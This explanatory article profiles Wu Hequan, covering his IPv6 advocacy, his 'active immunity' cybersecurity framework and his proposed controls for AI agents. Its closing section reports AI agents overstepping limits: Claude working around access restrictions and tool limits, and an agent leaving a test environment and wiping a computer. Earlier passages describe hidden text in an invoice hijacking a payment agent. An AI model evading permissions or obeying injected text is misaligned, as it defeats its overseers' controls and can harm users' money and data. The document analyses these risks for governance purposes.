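# Wu Hequan on internet policy and the governance of artificial intelligence

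## Who is Wu Hequan, and what part has he played in Chinese internet policy?

Wu Hequan (邬贺铨; born 16 January 1943) is a Chinese telecommunications engineer who advises the Chinese state on internet policy. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, one of the country's two national academies, and was its vice president from 2002 to 2010. From 2013 he headed the Internet Society of China, the country's internet industry association. In policy, he mainly advocates IPv6, the version of the Internet Protocol that offers a practically unlimited supply of addresses, which are scarce under the older IPv4. In recent years he has also spoken about network and data security, AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves), and weighing the growth of AI against its risks.

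### Career

Wu comes from Guangzhou. He entered the Wuhan University of Posts and Telecommunications in 1960 and joined the research institute of the posts ministry in 1964. He worked at a telecommunications factory in Meishan, Sichuan, from 1969, and for the telecommunications authorities in Chongqing from 1975 to 1993. His field was optical transmission. He won a state science prize for a system that carried 155 and 622 megabits a second under the synchronous digital hierarchy, a standard for combining many telephone and data channels on one optical fibre using a common clock.

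In the 1990s he became vice president and chief engineer of the China Academy of Telecommunications Technology, a state research institute, and vice president of the equipment maker Datang Telecom. Biographies disagree on the dates. One has him in both posts from June 1993 to January 2002, while the World Economic Forum's undated profile, *Wu Hequan*, gives 1997 to 2003 for the institute and doesn't mention Datang. The biographies agree that he was elected to the Academy of Engineering in 1999 and became its vice president in 2002.

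Wu left the presidency of the Internet Society of China between July 2019 and July 2020. He was still president when he spoke at the China Internet Conference in July 2019, but a chronology by China IGF, the national internet governance forum, lists Shang Bing as president on 24 July 2020. Wu's World Economic Forum profile, which still gives him the title, is out of date. He has kept other roles since, including the honorary chairmanship of the Internet Security Conference, a yearly cybersecurity event.

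His honours mostly concern networks. The IPv6 Forum's *2019 New Internet IPv6 HALL of FAME* (2019) lists him among the first members, admitted in Nanjing in 2018, alongside Vint Cerf of Google and the Japanese internet pioneer Jun Murai. In 2024 the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that holds a yearly summit in Wuzhen, gave him one of its first Distinguished Contribution Awards. China Daily's profile for the award, *Wu Hequan* (2025), credits him with leading major 3G, 4G and 5G projects and with many years in the International Telecommunication Union's standards groups. It also shows his close ties to the organisation honouring him, whose summit he had attended for 11 years running and whose technology awards jury he had chaired for nine.

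### What his posts allow him to decide

None of these positions gives Wu the power to make rules. The title of academician is a lifelong honour. Ministries and the press listen to those who hold it, but it gives them no vote on policy.

More than 70 sponsors, including network operators, equipment makers and research institutes, founded the Internet Society of China, an industry association, on 25 May 2001. It says its tasks include self-discipline in the industry, protecting users' interests and supporting policymaking. It can get its more than 1,200 members to agree on a code of conduct, and it can pass their views to officials, but it cannot license or fine companies. It is also close to the state: Shang Bing had been a vice minister of industry and information technology and chairman of China Mobile.

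Wu's most direct link to policy is a third body, the Expert Committee for Promoting Large-Scale IPv6 Deployment and Application (推进IPv6规模部署和应用专家委员会), which he directs. According to the committee's technical white paper, *“IPv6+”技术白皮书（2024）* (2024), the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the national IPv6 plan in November 2017, and the Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries guided the committee's creation. The Party's central cyberspace commission issued the latest plan, for 2026 to 2030, and the Cyberspace Administration will coordinate the ministries that carry it out, according to Xinhua's *2030年我国IPv6活跃用户数有望达9.5亿* (2026). The committee advises, publishes yearly statistics, and produces standards surveys and guides such as the *IPv6 使用手册（2021 年版）* (2021), a manual with settings for home networks and users' devices.

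Wu described one case of such advice in CGTN's *China's IPv6 network users account for 20% of total internet users* (2019), recalling that "we've suggested that the government websites play a leading role". He said that these websites and state-owned enterprises had done a good job, but that private websites still had a lot to do. His remarks are consistent with his advice having the most effect where the state can give orders, but they are his own account and do not show that officials acted because of him.

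### Why IPv6 needs a policy

An IPv4 address has 32 bits, which allows 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, addresses. An IPv6 address has 128 bits, which allows 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, addresses. That is 2^96, or roughly 8 × 10^28, IPv6 addresses for every IPv4 address.

Operators have made the limited supply of IPv4 addresses last longer with network address translation (NAT). A router gives private addresses to the devices behind it and rewrites their outgoing packets so that the devices share one public address. The devices can open connections to computers outside the network, but those computers cannot easily open connections to them.

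IPv4 and IPv6 do not work together directly because their packets have different headers. An IPv4 header has room only for 32-bit source and destination addresses, so a computer that has only IPv4 cannot address a server that has only IPv6, and the server could not reply. Engineers get round this by running both versions side by side ("dual stack"), wrapping packets of one version inside packets of the other, or putting a translator between them. Dual stack is the least disruptive, but every network has to keep running two systems. No single operator or website gains much by dropping IPv4 before the others do, which is the usual argument for a push from the state.

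In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration and two other state bodies set out what they wanted by 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Avis sur l’accélération du déploiement et de l’application à grande échelle* (2021), a rough French translation of their notice, contains separate demands for each part of the chain:

- Operators were to make IPv6 perform as well as IPv4, upgrade their access networks and interconnection points, and try out networks that run IPv6 alone.
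- Government websites, and the main commercial websites and apps, were to reach 80 percent IPv6 support by 2023 and 95 percent by 2025.
- Makers of home wireless routers were to ship new models with IPv6 switched on.
- The country as a whole was to have 800 million active IPv6 users by the end of 2025, with IPv6 carrying 70 percent of mobile traffic and 20 percent of fixed-network traffic.

### Users and traffic

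Wu supplied some of the running totals for IPv6 at the 2019 conference and at an industry event in October 2021, which Li (2021) covered in *China Is Global Leader of Next-Gen IPv6 Infrastructure, Experts Say*. Later counts come from white papers. China Daily (2024) reported one of them, and *China reports major IPv6 growth* (2025), from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, summarised the expert committee's 2025 report. The most recent full set is in the committee's *中国IPv6发展报告（2026）* (2026).

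| Date | Active IPv6 users | Share of internet users | IPv6 share of traffic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | no figure | about 20% | "relatively low" | Wu, in CGTN |
| August 2021 | 551 million | 54.5% | 22.9% | Wu, in Li |
| May 2024 | 794 million | 72.7% | no figure | China Daily |
| September 2025 | 865 million | 77% | 34% | APNIC |
| December 2025 | 869 million | 77.38% | 33.79% | the expert committee |

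China missed the 2017 plan's early targets of 200 million active users by the end of 2018 and more than 500 million by 2020. Wu's figure of 20 percent, applied to the 829 million internet users that CGTN cited, gives about 166 million half a year after the first deadline. The committee's 2026 report gives growth of 88 percent over five years, which implies about 462 million at the end of 2020. The three 2025 targets for users and traffic were within reach early, and China passed them all.

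Wu gave 22.9 percent as IPv6's share of all traffic in 2021, but this needs correcting because the figure makes sense only for mobile networks. The growth rates in the 2026 report imply that around the end of 2020, IPv6 carried about 17 percent of mobile traffic and only 4 percent of fixed traffic. A mobile share of 22.9 percent some months later is also consistent with the 50.08 percent that *IPv6 Traffic on China's Mobile Network Tops 50% for the First Time* (Zhang, 2023) reported for February 2023. If the 2021 figure covers only mobile traffic, the table's rise from 22.9 to 34 percent is not evidence of slow growth, because the two figures measure different things.

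The same report explains why a country can have 77 percent of its users on IPv6 but only 34 percent of its traffic. At the end of 2025, IPv6 carried 70.85 percent of mobile traffic and 32.38 percent of fixed traffic, which here includes traffic leaving data centres. The overall share was 33.79 percent, so mobile networks can account for only about 4 percent of total traffic. The overall share therefore depends almost entirely on fixed lines and data centres, where IPv6 use is lowest.

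A count of users also treats light and heavy use alike. Someone who opens a chat app over IPv6 on their phone adds one to the total, even if they stream films at home over IPv4 every evening. A connection uses IPv6 only if both ends and everything between them support it. In 2019 Wu blamed household gateways, the links between operators, and private websites for limiting IPv6 use. Since then operators have switched on IPv6 in 98.41 percent of home gateways, by the committee's count for June 2026. Services at the other end of the connection now lag. At ten large cloud providers, virtual servers were as easy to reach over IPv6 as over IPv4 in only 17 of 49 zones. Some AI apps, including DeepSeek, still had less than 20 percent of their traffic on IPv6. Among 100 heavily visited commercial websites, 91 offered a home page over IPv6. Wu had told his 2021 audience that all of the top 100 commercial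 sites and apps had already moved to IPv6, so either the lists differ or he was counting a looser kind of support.

The committee describes the remaining work as moving the last 10 to 20 percent of traffic, which is the hardest to move. That description fits mobile networks, but two thirds of traffic overall has yet to move, and the government has lowered its targets. In the 2021 notice, it expected a complete move to IPv6 alone about five years after 2025. The new plan, as summarised in TMTPost's *《深化互联网协议第六版（IPv6）技术创新和融合应用实施方案（2026—2030年）》发布* (2026), sets targets of 38 percent of traffic by 2027 and 42 percent by 2030.

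Wu is impatient for the move to IPv6. On 28 July 2026 he told a conference in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, that IPv4 with NAT cannot give AI the direct connections it needs. He also said that dual stack, which runs IPv4 and IPv6 together, holds back AI agents, which could have their own addresses. Jiang (蒋, 2026), in *邬贺铨院士：智能互联网开启IPv6发展新征程*, also reported that Wu compared 43 percent IPv6 use worldwide with 77 percent in China. The worldwide figure comes from APNIC's measurements and the Chinese figure from China's own monitoring platform, so the two are only roughly comparable.

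### Lasting addresses and privacy

IPv6 is attractive because it has enough addresses for every device, but that also lets a device keep the same address, so anyone who sees the address twice knows it is the same device.

The problem is worst with an older way of assigning addresses. The first half of an IPv6 address normally identifies the network and the second half the device. *IPv6 Security Myth #5* (2015), from the international Internet Society, which is separate from the Chinese one, explains that a device could build the second half from the permanent hardware number of its network card. A laptop would then keep the same 64 bits at home and at the office, and a website could link the visits. NAT had incidentally given some protection against this, since a whole household or company appears under one address.

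The technical response is to make the second half of the address random and change it often. York (2014), in *IPv6 Privacy Addresses Provide Protection Against Surveillance And Tracking*, wrote that almost every phone and computer on IPv6 already did this, usually changing it once a day. This helps, but Saidi, Gasser and Smaragdakis (2022), in *One bad apple can spoil your IPv6 privacy*, found a substantial fraction of users still at risk, even where providers also change the network half. If one old device in the home never changes its half of the address, it can link each new network prefix to the same household.

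Temporary addresses also do not hide users from the network operator, which knows which subscriber it gave a prefix to. In China that matters more than tracking by advertisers. ServerNews' *IPv6+ с цензурой* (2026) relayed a judgement by The Register, a British technology site, that "IPv6+", a Chinese set of extensions to the protocol, makes it easier to control what users do online. The committee's 2026 report gives this some support, since its goals for the next stage of IPv6+ include tracing every flow of data and controlling all data that leaves a domain. But the report presents these as features of a trusted network for moving data, and does not mention monitoring individuals.

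Wu has no known public statement on lasting addresses. In his Xiong'an speech, he discussed security in terms of encrypted tunnels and identity checks. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, came closer to the subject in *筑牢智能时代网络根基 人工智能大模型IPv6能力提升专项行动启动* (Cui 崔, 2026), an article that also quotes Wu. Wang said one advantage of IPv6 is that it gives a clearer basis for identifying users, devices and agents and controlling their access.

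### Views on internet governance

At the China Internet Conference in July 2021, while the government was tightening its rules for the internet industry, Wu argued that regulation was meant to make growth "better and faster". Zhang Yidi (张, 2021) reported his reasoning in *加强互联网对实体经济的支撑*. Wu said the state had been tolerant and had given companies many chances to learn by trial and error. Problems had followed, but he did not blame them all on fast growth, and he said a company that obeys the rules can still grow fast. He added that the industry had to protect users' interests and privacy and pay attention to national security as it grew. He did not say what should happen when those aims conflict.

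After the 2024 award, Wu called in general terms on technologists and communities around the world to share in developing and governing the internet. He was more specific in an August 2026 speech on the internet's names and addresses, which a hierarchy currently manages. ICANN, a nonprofit organisation in California, oversees the top of the domain name system and passes blocks of addresses to five regional registries, including APNIC. In *邬贺铨：AI兴起 互联网基础资源技术创新正当时*, Chen (陈, 2026) paraphrases Wu as saying that either a central hierarchy or a decentralised alliance could keep every name and address unique. In Wu's view, the hierarchy is mature and had a head start, but it concentrates resources and could be safer and fairer. He said that for historical reasons China has usually been in a passive position when it seeks such resources, and that the world needs a fairer way to allocate them.

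Wu did not name an organisation or choose between the two models. His complaint fits IPv4 better than IPv6. According to his committee, mainland China held 13.97 percent of all allocated IPv6 addresses at the end of 2025, the second-largest share in the world.

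## How does he think networks and data should be protected as AI spreads?

Wu argues that AI has made attacks too fast for defenders who act only once the damage has begun, so security systems must use AI to anticipate and block them. He calls this "active immunity" and wants security companies to sell it as a continuing service. He made the case most fully on 24 June 2026 at the Internet Security Conference in Beijing, although he had made most of its points in earlier speeches.

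### Earlier speeches, 2019 to 2023

At a big data expo in May 2019, Wu said that analysing large amounts of data helps defenders find threats over a wider area and notice new features of attacks. He added that big data has to work together with AI and the internet of things, according to China Daily's *Expert opinion voiced at big data expo* (2019). The report doesn't give his reasoning, but the idea is familiar. For example, a failed login that means little at one company suggests an attack if it happens at 500 companies within an hour.

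By 2022 he was talking about organisations as well as technology. China Daily's *Protecting data key to economic security* (2022) quotes him at that year's Internet Security Conference calling digital security "a systematic project" that involved management, processes and teams. He used "digital security" broadly, to mean protecting networks, data and the businesses that depend on them.

On 9 August 2023, at the next conference, Wu said that the AI age required companies to replace hardware-based, fragmented and poorly coordinated protection with cloud services. He meant the common arrangement in which a company buys separate security products that do not share what they detect. Ma (马, 2023), in *第十一届互联网安全大会开幕*, reported other speakers' worries about generative AI, which produces text and images. Wu gave more general reasons for the change, saying that attackers keep overtaking defenders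 and that digital systems had become more complex. He did not explain how AI changed the attacks.

### The argument for active immunity

Wu gave that explanation in 2026. *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (赖 and 黄, 2026), published two weeks after the speech, has the fullest account. Traditional attacks, Wu said, depend heavily on manual work, but an AI agent can examine a network, plan a route into it and carry out the intrusion by itself. Several agents can share information and divide the work, which lets them attack through many entrances almost simultaneously. They also learn from each attempt, so their methods keep changing.

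Wu compared the usual defence to putting out fires wherever they break out. He said this was tolerable against human attackers, but against large groups of AI agents the defenders are always slightly too late. Ma (马, 2026), in *防新型网络攻击，中国启动“磐石之盾”*, quotes him as saying that time is the agents' greatest advantage. Wu concluded that defenders need AI to hunt threats, detect anomalies and respond automatically, within a five-stage framework of prediction, defence, detection, response and recovery.

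Press accounts of the speech list the stages without defining them, so an invented example may help. Suppose that AI agents attack a hospital's patient records overnight. One tries stolen staff passwords, another probes a server that lacks the latest security fixes, and a third comes in through a supplier's connection. Under the old approach, three security products each log something odd, but nobody compares the logs. In the morning, staff find the records locked. They disconnect the system, restore the records from a backup and fix the server, but the attackers still have the copies they made.

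Under Wu's approach, the same night might go like this:

- **Prediction:** Before any attack, the hospital looks for its own weak points. It finds the outdated server and notices that the supplier can reach far more than it needs.
- **Defence:** It fixes the server and restricts the supplier to the one machine it maintains.
- **Detection:** The attackers still get in with a clerk's stolen password. The clerk normally opens about 40 records a day, so the software notices when the account asks for 4,000 at three in the morning.
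- **Response:** The software suspends the account within seconds and leaves the wards' access alone.
- **Recovery:** Staff restore any altered records from a clean copy, replace the password, and use what they learned in the next round of prediction.

The hospital loses a few records instead of all of them. Much of the improvement comes from fixing the server and limiting access, which don't require AI. AI matters most for detection and response at an hour when few people are watching.

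Others have used similar stages and the same name. The last four stages correspond closely to functions in the cybersecurity framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology first published in 2014. Zhao Chunjiang, another academician, also called for active immunity at the 2026 conference, and Xiong (熊, 2026), in *读懂2.8秒里的智能时代网络安全“攻防战”*, used it as an ordinary term that September. The word "immunity" also overstates the protection offered, since a plan with a recovery stage assumes that some attacks will succeed.

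### How fast attacks have become

Evidence from 2026 supports Wu on speed. Yang Xiaoning, Huawei's global cybersecurity officer, told a forum on 14 September that the contest between attackers and defenders is now measured in hours, while the industry takes about 43 days on average to fix a serious flaw. Cui and Wang (崔 and 王, 2026), in *从被动防御向主动协同、智能防御转变*, also report Yang's view that software flaws have become attackers' most important way in, replacing stolen identities and passwords. Huawei sells security products, but the gap between hours and 43 days is so wide that the point would hold even if the figures were far off.

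AI has also made flaws cheaper to find. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said at the June conference that Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, had made finding them about a hundred times faster, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Zhou is a competitor with a product to promote, but academic work points in the same direction. Whitzard, an agent built at Fudan University in Shanghai, reproduced 91.2 percent of the real-world flaws in a benchmark called CyberGym, according to CGAIG's *Fudan Team Ranks Second Globally in Latest International AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026). Reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering a new one, but it is the skill an attacker needs during the 43 days before a fix arrives.

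The number of capable attackers may grow too. In April 2026, scientists including Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in London and signed a statement on AI-driven attacks. They warned that, on current trends, groups with limited technical ability could gain some state-level means of attack within a year. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research summarized the statement in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The summary includes no measurements to support the experts' one-year forecast.

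Yang's numbers may also be a reason to put more emphasis on faster repair. If attackers can use a flaw within a day and the fix takes 43 days, the hospital is exposed for 42 days. Cutting detection time from an hour to a minute would hardly shorten that period. Faster repair would, and it often depends on routine work such as testing an update and finding a time to restart the machines. Wu's framework could cover repair under defence, but his reported remarks concentrate on warning and blocking.

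### Can anyone predict an unknown flaw?

Prediction works well when organisations look for their own weak points before attackers find them. Xiong describes routine inspections in Shandong province that found serious flaws in an online platform and a state company's payment system in time to prevent the leak of nearly 10,000 sensitive records. AI can extend such searches. Anthropic and other US technology companies are using Mythos to look for flaws in critical software through Project Glasswing, and Chinese companies launched a comparable scheme, Shield of Rock (磐石之盾), at the June conference.

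Finding more flaws also creates more work. China Daily's *AI agents seen reshaping cybersecurity* (2026) reports that 360's flaw-finding agent had discovered 3,432 flaws and that regulators had confirmed 105 of them, or about 3 percent. Some of the rest may be duplicates or mistakes, and others may not have been checked yet.

No one can be sure that a search has found every flaw. According to Xiong, China Southern Power Grid's protection system finds more than 92 percent of flaws, but engineers can calculate that rate only from known flaws. In a January 2026 talk covered in Ma's *生成式AI加速演进，新挑战怎么防* (2026), Wu Jiangxing (邬江兴), an academician who shares Wu Hequan's surname, argued that the design of today's computers makes it impossible to rule out flaws completely.

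Detection can partly fill the gap because it is based on behaviour. In the hospital example, the software could flag the request for 4,000 records as unusual without any information about how the attacker got the password. But an attacker who took only 40 records a day could avoid detection, because the requests would resemble the clerk's normal work.

Wu Jiangxing prefers to deal with unknown flaws when systems are designed. Guo (郭, 2026), in *邬江兴：AI驱动的智能自主攻击正在超越人类专家能力边界*, reports an October speech in which he called for building immunity into the structure of digital systems. One method he developed runs several differently built versions of the same program and compares their outputs. The versions are unlikely to share a flaw, so a disagreement between them can expose an attack that nobody foresaw. The method costs more, and it does not stop a thief with a valid password, which every version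 will accept. Replacing the systems already in use would also take years, so Wu Hequan's approach is more useful to a hospital that has to protect the computers it owns now.

### The cost of a false alarm

A false alarm wastes a few minutes when a person reads each alarm, but software that blocks automatically can respond to one by locking a doctor out of a patient's allergy record during an emergency.

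At the 2023 conference Zhou gave figures for a large model that judged whether an alarm was a real attack. It was right 96 to 97 percent of the time, he said, and 360 would put it into use above 99 percent. People did well to exceed 80 percent. These figures sound reassuring, but the result depends on how rare real attacks are. If a fraction *p* of alarms are real and the system judges both real and false ones correctly with probability *a*, then the share of its blocks that are justified is

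*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)).

Suppose that a hospital gets 1,000 alarms a day and 10 of them are real:

| Accuracy | Attacks blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| 97% | about 10 | about 30 | 25% |
| 99% | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |

Even at Zhou's target, half of the blocks would stop someone who was doing their job. The power grid's system has an "alarm accuracy" of 96.8 percent, a term Xiong does not define. If it means the share of alarms that are genuine, the system does better than Zhou's target, but 32 of every thousand alarms would still be false, and the figure would not count attacks that raised no alarm.

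Going back to human judgement for everything is not realistic either. Wang (2026), in *Integrating False Positive Reduction and LLM-Based Multi-Agent System into IHEP's SOC*, describes security staff at the Institute of High Energy Physics slowly processing huge volumes of data and complex alarms by hand. A sensible compromise is to let software take small, reversible steps by itself, such as pausing a bulk download, but require a person's approval before it shuts down anything patients depend on. Wu sets no such limit in his reported remarks, though he had discussed the risks of AI agents themselves a few months earlier in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026).

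### Selling services, and the link with 360

Wu told the 2026 conference that security companies must move from selling products to selling capability, and that the first to do so would have the advantage. He said they should review an AI agent's security while the customer develops it, monitor it in real time once it is running, and reassess the risks whenever it changes.

This is also 360's sales pitch. Zhou, who chairs the conference, said at the 2022 event that security companies should become "service-centric". The theme of the 2023 conference was "security as a service", which Wu cited approvingly in his speech. 360 planned to show its own security agents at the 2026 conference, according to Huanqiu's (环球网) *ISC.AI 2026定档6月24日* (2026), and it also launched an automated defence system that year. Wu made the argument at a conference whose host stood to gain from it, though his honorary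 chairmanship does not show that he profits from 360's sales. Other vendors make similar arguments. In *Proactive security model key in AI age* (Li, 2026), an executive of the US company Palo Alto Networks urges businesses to replace reactive security with proactive, autonomous defence.

The argument is still a good one for smaller organisations. A clinic cannot afford staff to watch its network all night, and a provider that sees an attack on one customer can protect the others within minutes. This is Wu's 2019 point about large amounts of data. In a 2022 survey, about 77 percent of small and medium-sized companies said they could not deal effectively with digital security risks. 360's think tank helped produce the survey, so the exact figure may be inaccurate, but the shortage of skills is plausible.

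Services bring different risks. The provider needs deep access to its customers' systems, so anyone who breaks into the provider may reach all of them, and its mistakes spread just as widely. In July 2024, a faulty update from the US security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Customers may also find it hard to judge what they are paying for, since a year without incidents may be due to luck rather than good protection. A contract could address some of these problems by setting repair times, requiring outside tests and making the provider pay for wrongful blocks.

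Services also leave customers paying every year to protect poorly made products. Wu Jiangxing and colleagues (2025), in *网络安全战略与方法发展现状、趋势及展望*, recommend moving responsibility for security from users to manufacturers. The two policies are compatible, but a security company has little commercial reason to press for manufacturer responsibility, and Wu Hequan did not raise it in his reported remarks.

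### Data law, classification and trading

Wu is not known to have commented in detail on China's Data Security Law, which took effect on 1 September 2021, or on the classification and trading of data, which the law covers. In China Daily's 2022 article, the call for faster work on classification rules came from Sui Jing, a ministry official who spoke at a different event. Wu's closest remark is from 2023, when he said security services should help companies protect their data and trade secrets.

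Classification would matter a good deal to active immunity. The law requires the state to grade data by its importance and by the harm that a leak or tampering would cause. A hospital that has graded its data can set its software to block quickly around patient records and to allow more unusual activity around canteen menus. Data trading is a harder problem because a sale can expose patients without any break-in, and none of the five stages would stop a hospital from selling records that it should have kept.

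## What rules does he propose for AI agents?

Wu wants people to stay in charge of AI agents by limiting what each agent may do, recording what it does, and widening its authority only as it earns trust. He explained this in an interview with the newspaper China Economic Times, his most detailed known statement on governing AI. China Daily printed excerpts in English on 2 March 2026. In November he added proposals for checking and monitoring agents, just as 20 Chinese organisations issued a convention on the same subject.

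### How agents differ from large models

Wu described large models as essentially language models, which mainly use statistics to produce the most probable output. He said they do not truly perceive or understand the physical world, sometimes make things up, and struggle with practical jobs in industry. In his account, agents compensate for these weaknesses in two ways. The first is "closed-loop iteration", in which an agent acts, sees the result and remembers what worked, so it can avoid repeating a mistake. The second is "toolchain integration", which lets the agent use databases, other programs and other models.

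An agent usually relies on a large model to plan, so it can make things up and then act on them. Wu seems to accept this, since he listed the large model's training among the possible causes when an agent goes wrong. Even so, China Daily quotes him calling agents "new collaborative partners for humans". He would give them repetitive work and coordination, and leave high-level decisions and emotional judgement to people.

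### Three groups of risk

*从Agent到机器人，乌镇探讨AI治理中国方案* (Xu 徐, 2026) reported in November that agents already place orders and make payments for their users. In a hypothetical case, a small factory asks an agent to pay a packaging supplier 48,000 yuan. The agent finds the invoice in the company mailbox, compares it with the order, looks up the supplier's bank account and sends the money.

Wu worried first that agents cannot effectively verify what they learn, so they absorb false information and reason from it. If a clerk once let a mistaken handling fee through, an agent may treat the fee as normal and pay it every month. Agents that work together can also make conflicting decisions or compete for resources. For example, a purchasing agent might pay early to get a discount while another agent is saving the same cash for wages.

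Wu's second group of risks comes from autonomy. An agent may exceed its authority or act without approval. If it is told to "settle this today" and the account is short, it might take the missing money from the payroll account. He said it would then be extremely difficult to decide who is liable, because the cause might be the model's training, the tools, the agent's memory or an ambiguous instruction.

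Third, anyone who hacks an agent can reach every app and database that it can reach. A fraudster may even be able to redirect a payment without breaking in, by emailing an invoice with a new account number and a line of hidden text saying that the supplier has changed banks. Wu also warned about privacy, since agents have access to so much of what their users do. The factory's mailbox may contain sick notes as well as invoices, and the agent could pass the notes on to the supplier's agent.

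### The March remedies

Wu called for both regulation and technical measures. He proposed six remedies:

| Remedy | Main risk it answers | What it could mean for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions graded by risk | Exceeding authority | The agent can read orders freely, but cannot pay more than 10,000 yuan or add a new payee by itself. |
| A full record of behaviour | Unclear liability | A log keeps the agent's reasoning, its use of the bank's software and every change to its memory. |
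| Authority widened step by step | Exceeding authority | The agent spends a month only matching invoices to orders, then starts paying small regular bills. |
| Common protocols between agents | Conflict between agents | All the agents use the same invoice number and "paid" mark, so nobody pays twice. |
| Rules on consent to data use | Loss of privacy | The agent can open invoices but not staff records. |
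| A plan for a person to approve | Exceeding authority | The agent shows the payee, account and amount, and a clerk approves them before any money moves. |

The limits and stages in the last column are illustrations. Wu specified only the two ends of the permission scale. He would give agents full permission for simple information queries and set strict thresholds for finance and privacy.

Wu's six remedies cover some risks better than others. His first complaint was that agents cannot verify what they learn, but none of his remedies would check it for them. A record of memory updates would show when the agent learned to accept the handling fee, but someone would first have to suspect the fee. The factory could extend his approval rule by requiring a clerk to confirm any new "lesson" that affects payments. The remedies also address hacking only in part, since graded permissions limit how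 much a hijacked agent can steal but do not prevent the hijacking.

Widening an agent's authority step by step is sensible, but a clean record is limited evidence that the agent is reliable. An agent that gets 3 percent of payments wrong would still pay 100 small invoices without a mistake about one time in 20, since 0.97^100 is about 0.05. Paying small regular bills also doesn't test whether the agent would notice a forged change of bank account. An update to the agent's model can change how it behaves, so the factory should reduce its authority again until it has passed new tests. Wu did not mention this in the excerpts.

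### Checks before, during and after

Wu returned to the subject in *热点回应丨智能体进入“联网时代”？*, which Cui Shuang (崔, 2026) published on 5 November. He said that a traditional internet session makes one connection, while an agent may keep calling tools, large models and other agents. He added that agents learn and change, unlike ordinary apps, whose functions are fairly fixed.

Long chains matter because small error rates add up. Wei Tao, chief technology security officer at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, told a Shanghai forum in September that an agent that makes the wrong decision only 2 percent of the time can still do irreparable damage in the long run. Zhang Yuting (张, 2026) reported the remark in *如何管行为、管关系？*. If each step independently succeeds 98 percent of the time, a ten-step payment has an 82 percent chance of finishing without an error, and a 50-step task has a 36 percent chance.

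Wu proposed a three-stage system: checks before an agent starts, an audit of its behaviour while it runs, and tracing and collection of evidence afterwards. For example, a factory that uses an agent to pay invoices might first test it on a batch of dummy invoices, including one with a forged account number. During operation, software would compare each payment with the order. If a payment still went wrong, the log would show which document or tool had misled the agent.

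Much of this develops his March ideas and the security services he had described in June. The audit during operation is an important change of emphasis, because in March he had presented the record mainly as a way to find out who was responsible after something went wrong. He also called for technical security tests and a platform to monitor the security of agents. If one factory received a forged account number, such a platform could warn the others. Cui's article does not cover who would run it or what data companies would have to hand over.

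Wu's remedies are fairly conventional. In July, Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, listed identity checks, permission control, behaviour audits, anomaly monitoring and real-time response as future supports for agents, according to Guan's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (关, 2026). The overlap between the two suggests the ideas are sound, but makes it hard to trace any particular rule to Wu.

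### The industry convention

CAICT and companies including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant and 360 issued the Convention on Self-Discipline in the Development of Agents (智能体发展自律公约) in Wuzhen on 4 November 2026. The China Federation of Internet Societies organised the drafting. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) names most of the 20 organisations and lists eight commitments. Four concern safeguards (trust between agents, security, governance and users' rights), and four concern connecting agents, making them work together, using them in industry and sharing the technology widely. Press reports do not credit Wu with any part in the convention.

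Parts of the convention are close to what Wu wants. The signatories promise to assess risks in advance, monitor agents as they run, cut them off when they behave abnormally, and share information about threats. They also plan common ways to register agents, describe their capabilities and make their protocols compatible, according to 每经网's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共建智能体互联基础设施 加速智能体赋能千行百业* (2026). Common protocols may take time. Ao Li, CAICT's vice president, told Cui that connections between agents on different platforms were still in technical trials.

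Other clauses go beyond his list. 第一财经's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共同抵制利用智能体实施算法压榨、黑灰产等行为* (2026) reproduces the governance clause, in which the signatories promise to build rules into agents, test whether agents follow them, and oppose the use of agents to exploit people through algorithms.

The convention is voluntary. The signatories said they would accept supervision by industry bodies and the public, but press reports mention no penalties or deadlines. The convention is meant to carry out a call for industry self-discipline in government opinions on agents. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and two other agencies had issued these opinions by 8 May, the date of the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). Wu gave his interview two months earlier, but this does not show that he influenced the opinions.

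An earlier convention, on agents and personal information, deals more directly with his concern about consent. In July, 31 companies, including Tencent, Baidu and Meituan, signed it, according to 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026). Zhang Yuting reports that a mandatory national standard on the basic security of agents is in preparation, so binding rules may follow.

### Do agents respect limits?

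Graded permissions work only if an agent cannot get around them, and agents sometimes do. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Claude had also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

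Two of these behaviours fit Wu's scale poorly, because the agent was looking for information, a kind of task for which he would grant full permission. An agent can break a rule to answer a harmless query, so permissions should cover how it may get information as well as what it may ask for.

The same thing could happen with the invoice. If the agent may pay no more than 10,000 yuan at a time, it could split 48,000 yuan into five payments of 9,600. Each payment is within the limit, but together they defeat its purpose. A better rule would limit the total paid to one supplier in a week.

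It also matters where a limit is enforced. At the Shanghai forum, Wei Tao cited research in which about 80 percent of prohibitions written in ordinary language could be bypassed. Telling an agent never to pay a new account is therefore weak protection. The bank's software should refuse the payment even if the agent attempts it. A separate test environment is no protection either if the agent can leave it. Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, said that a student had told an agent to reproduce a software flaw in a closed environment, but the agent tried it on the student's work computer and wiped all the data, as Li Xinling (李, 2026) reported in *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*.

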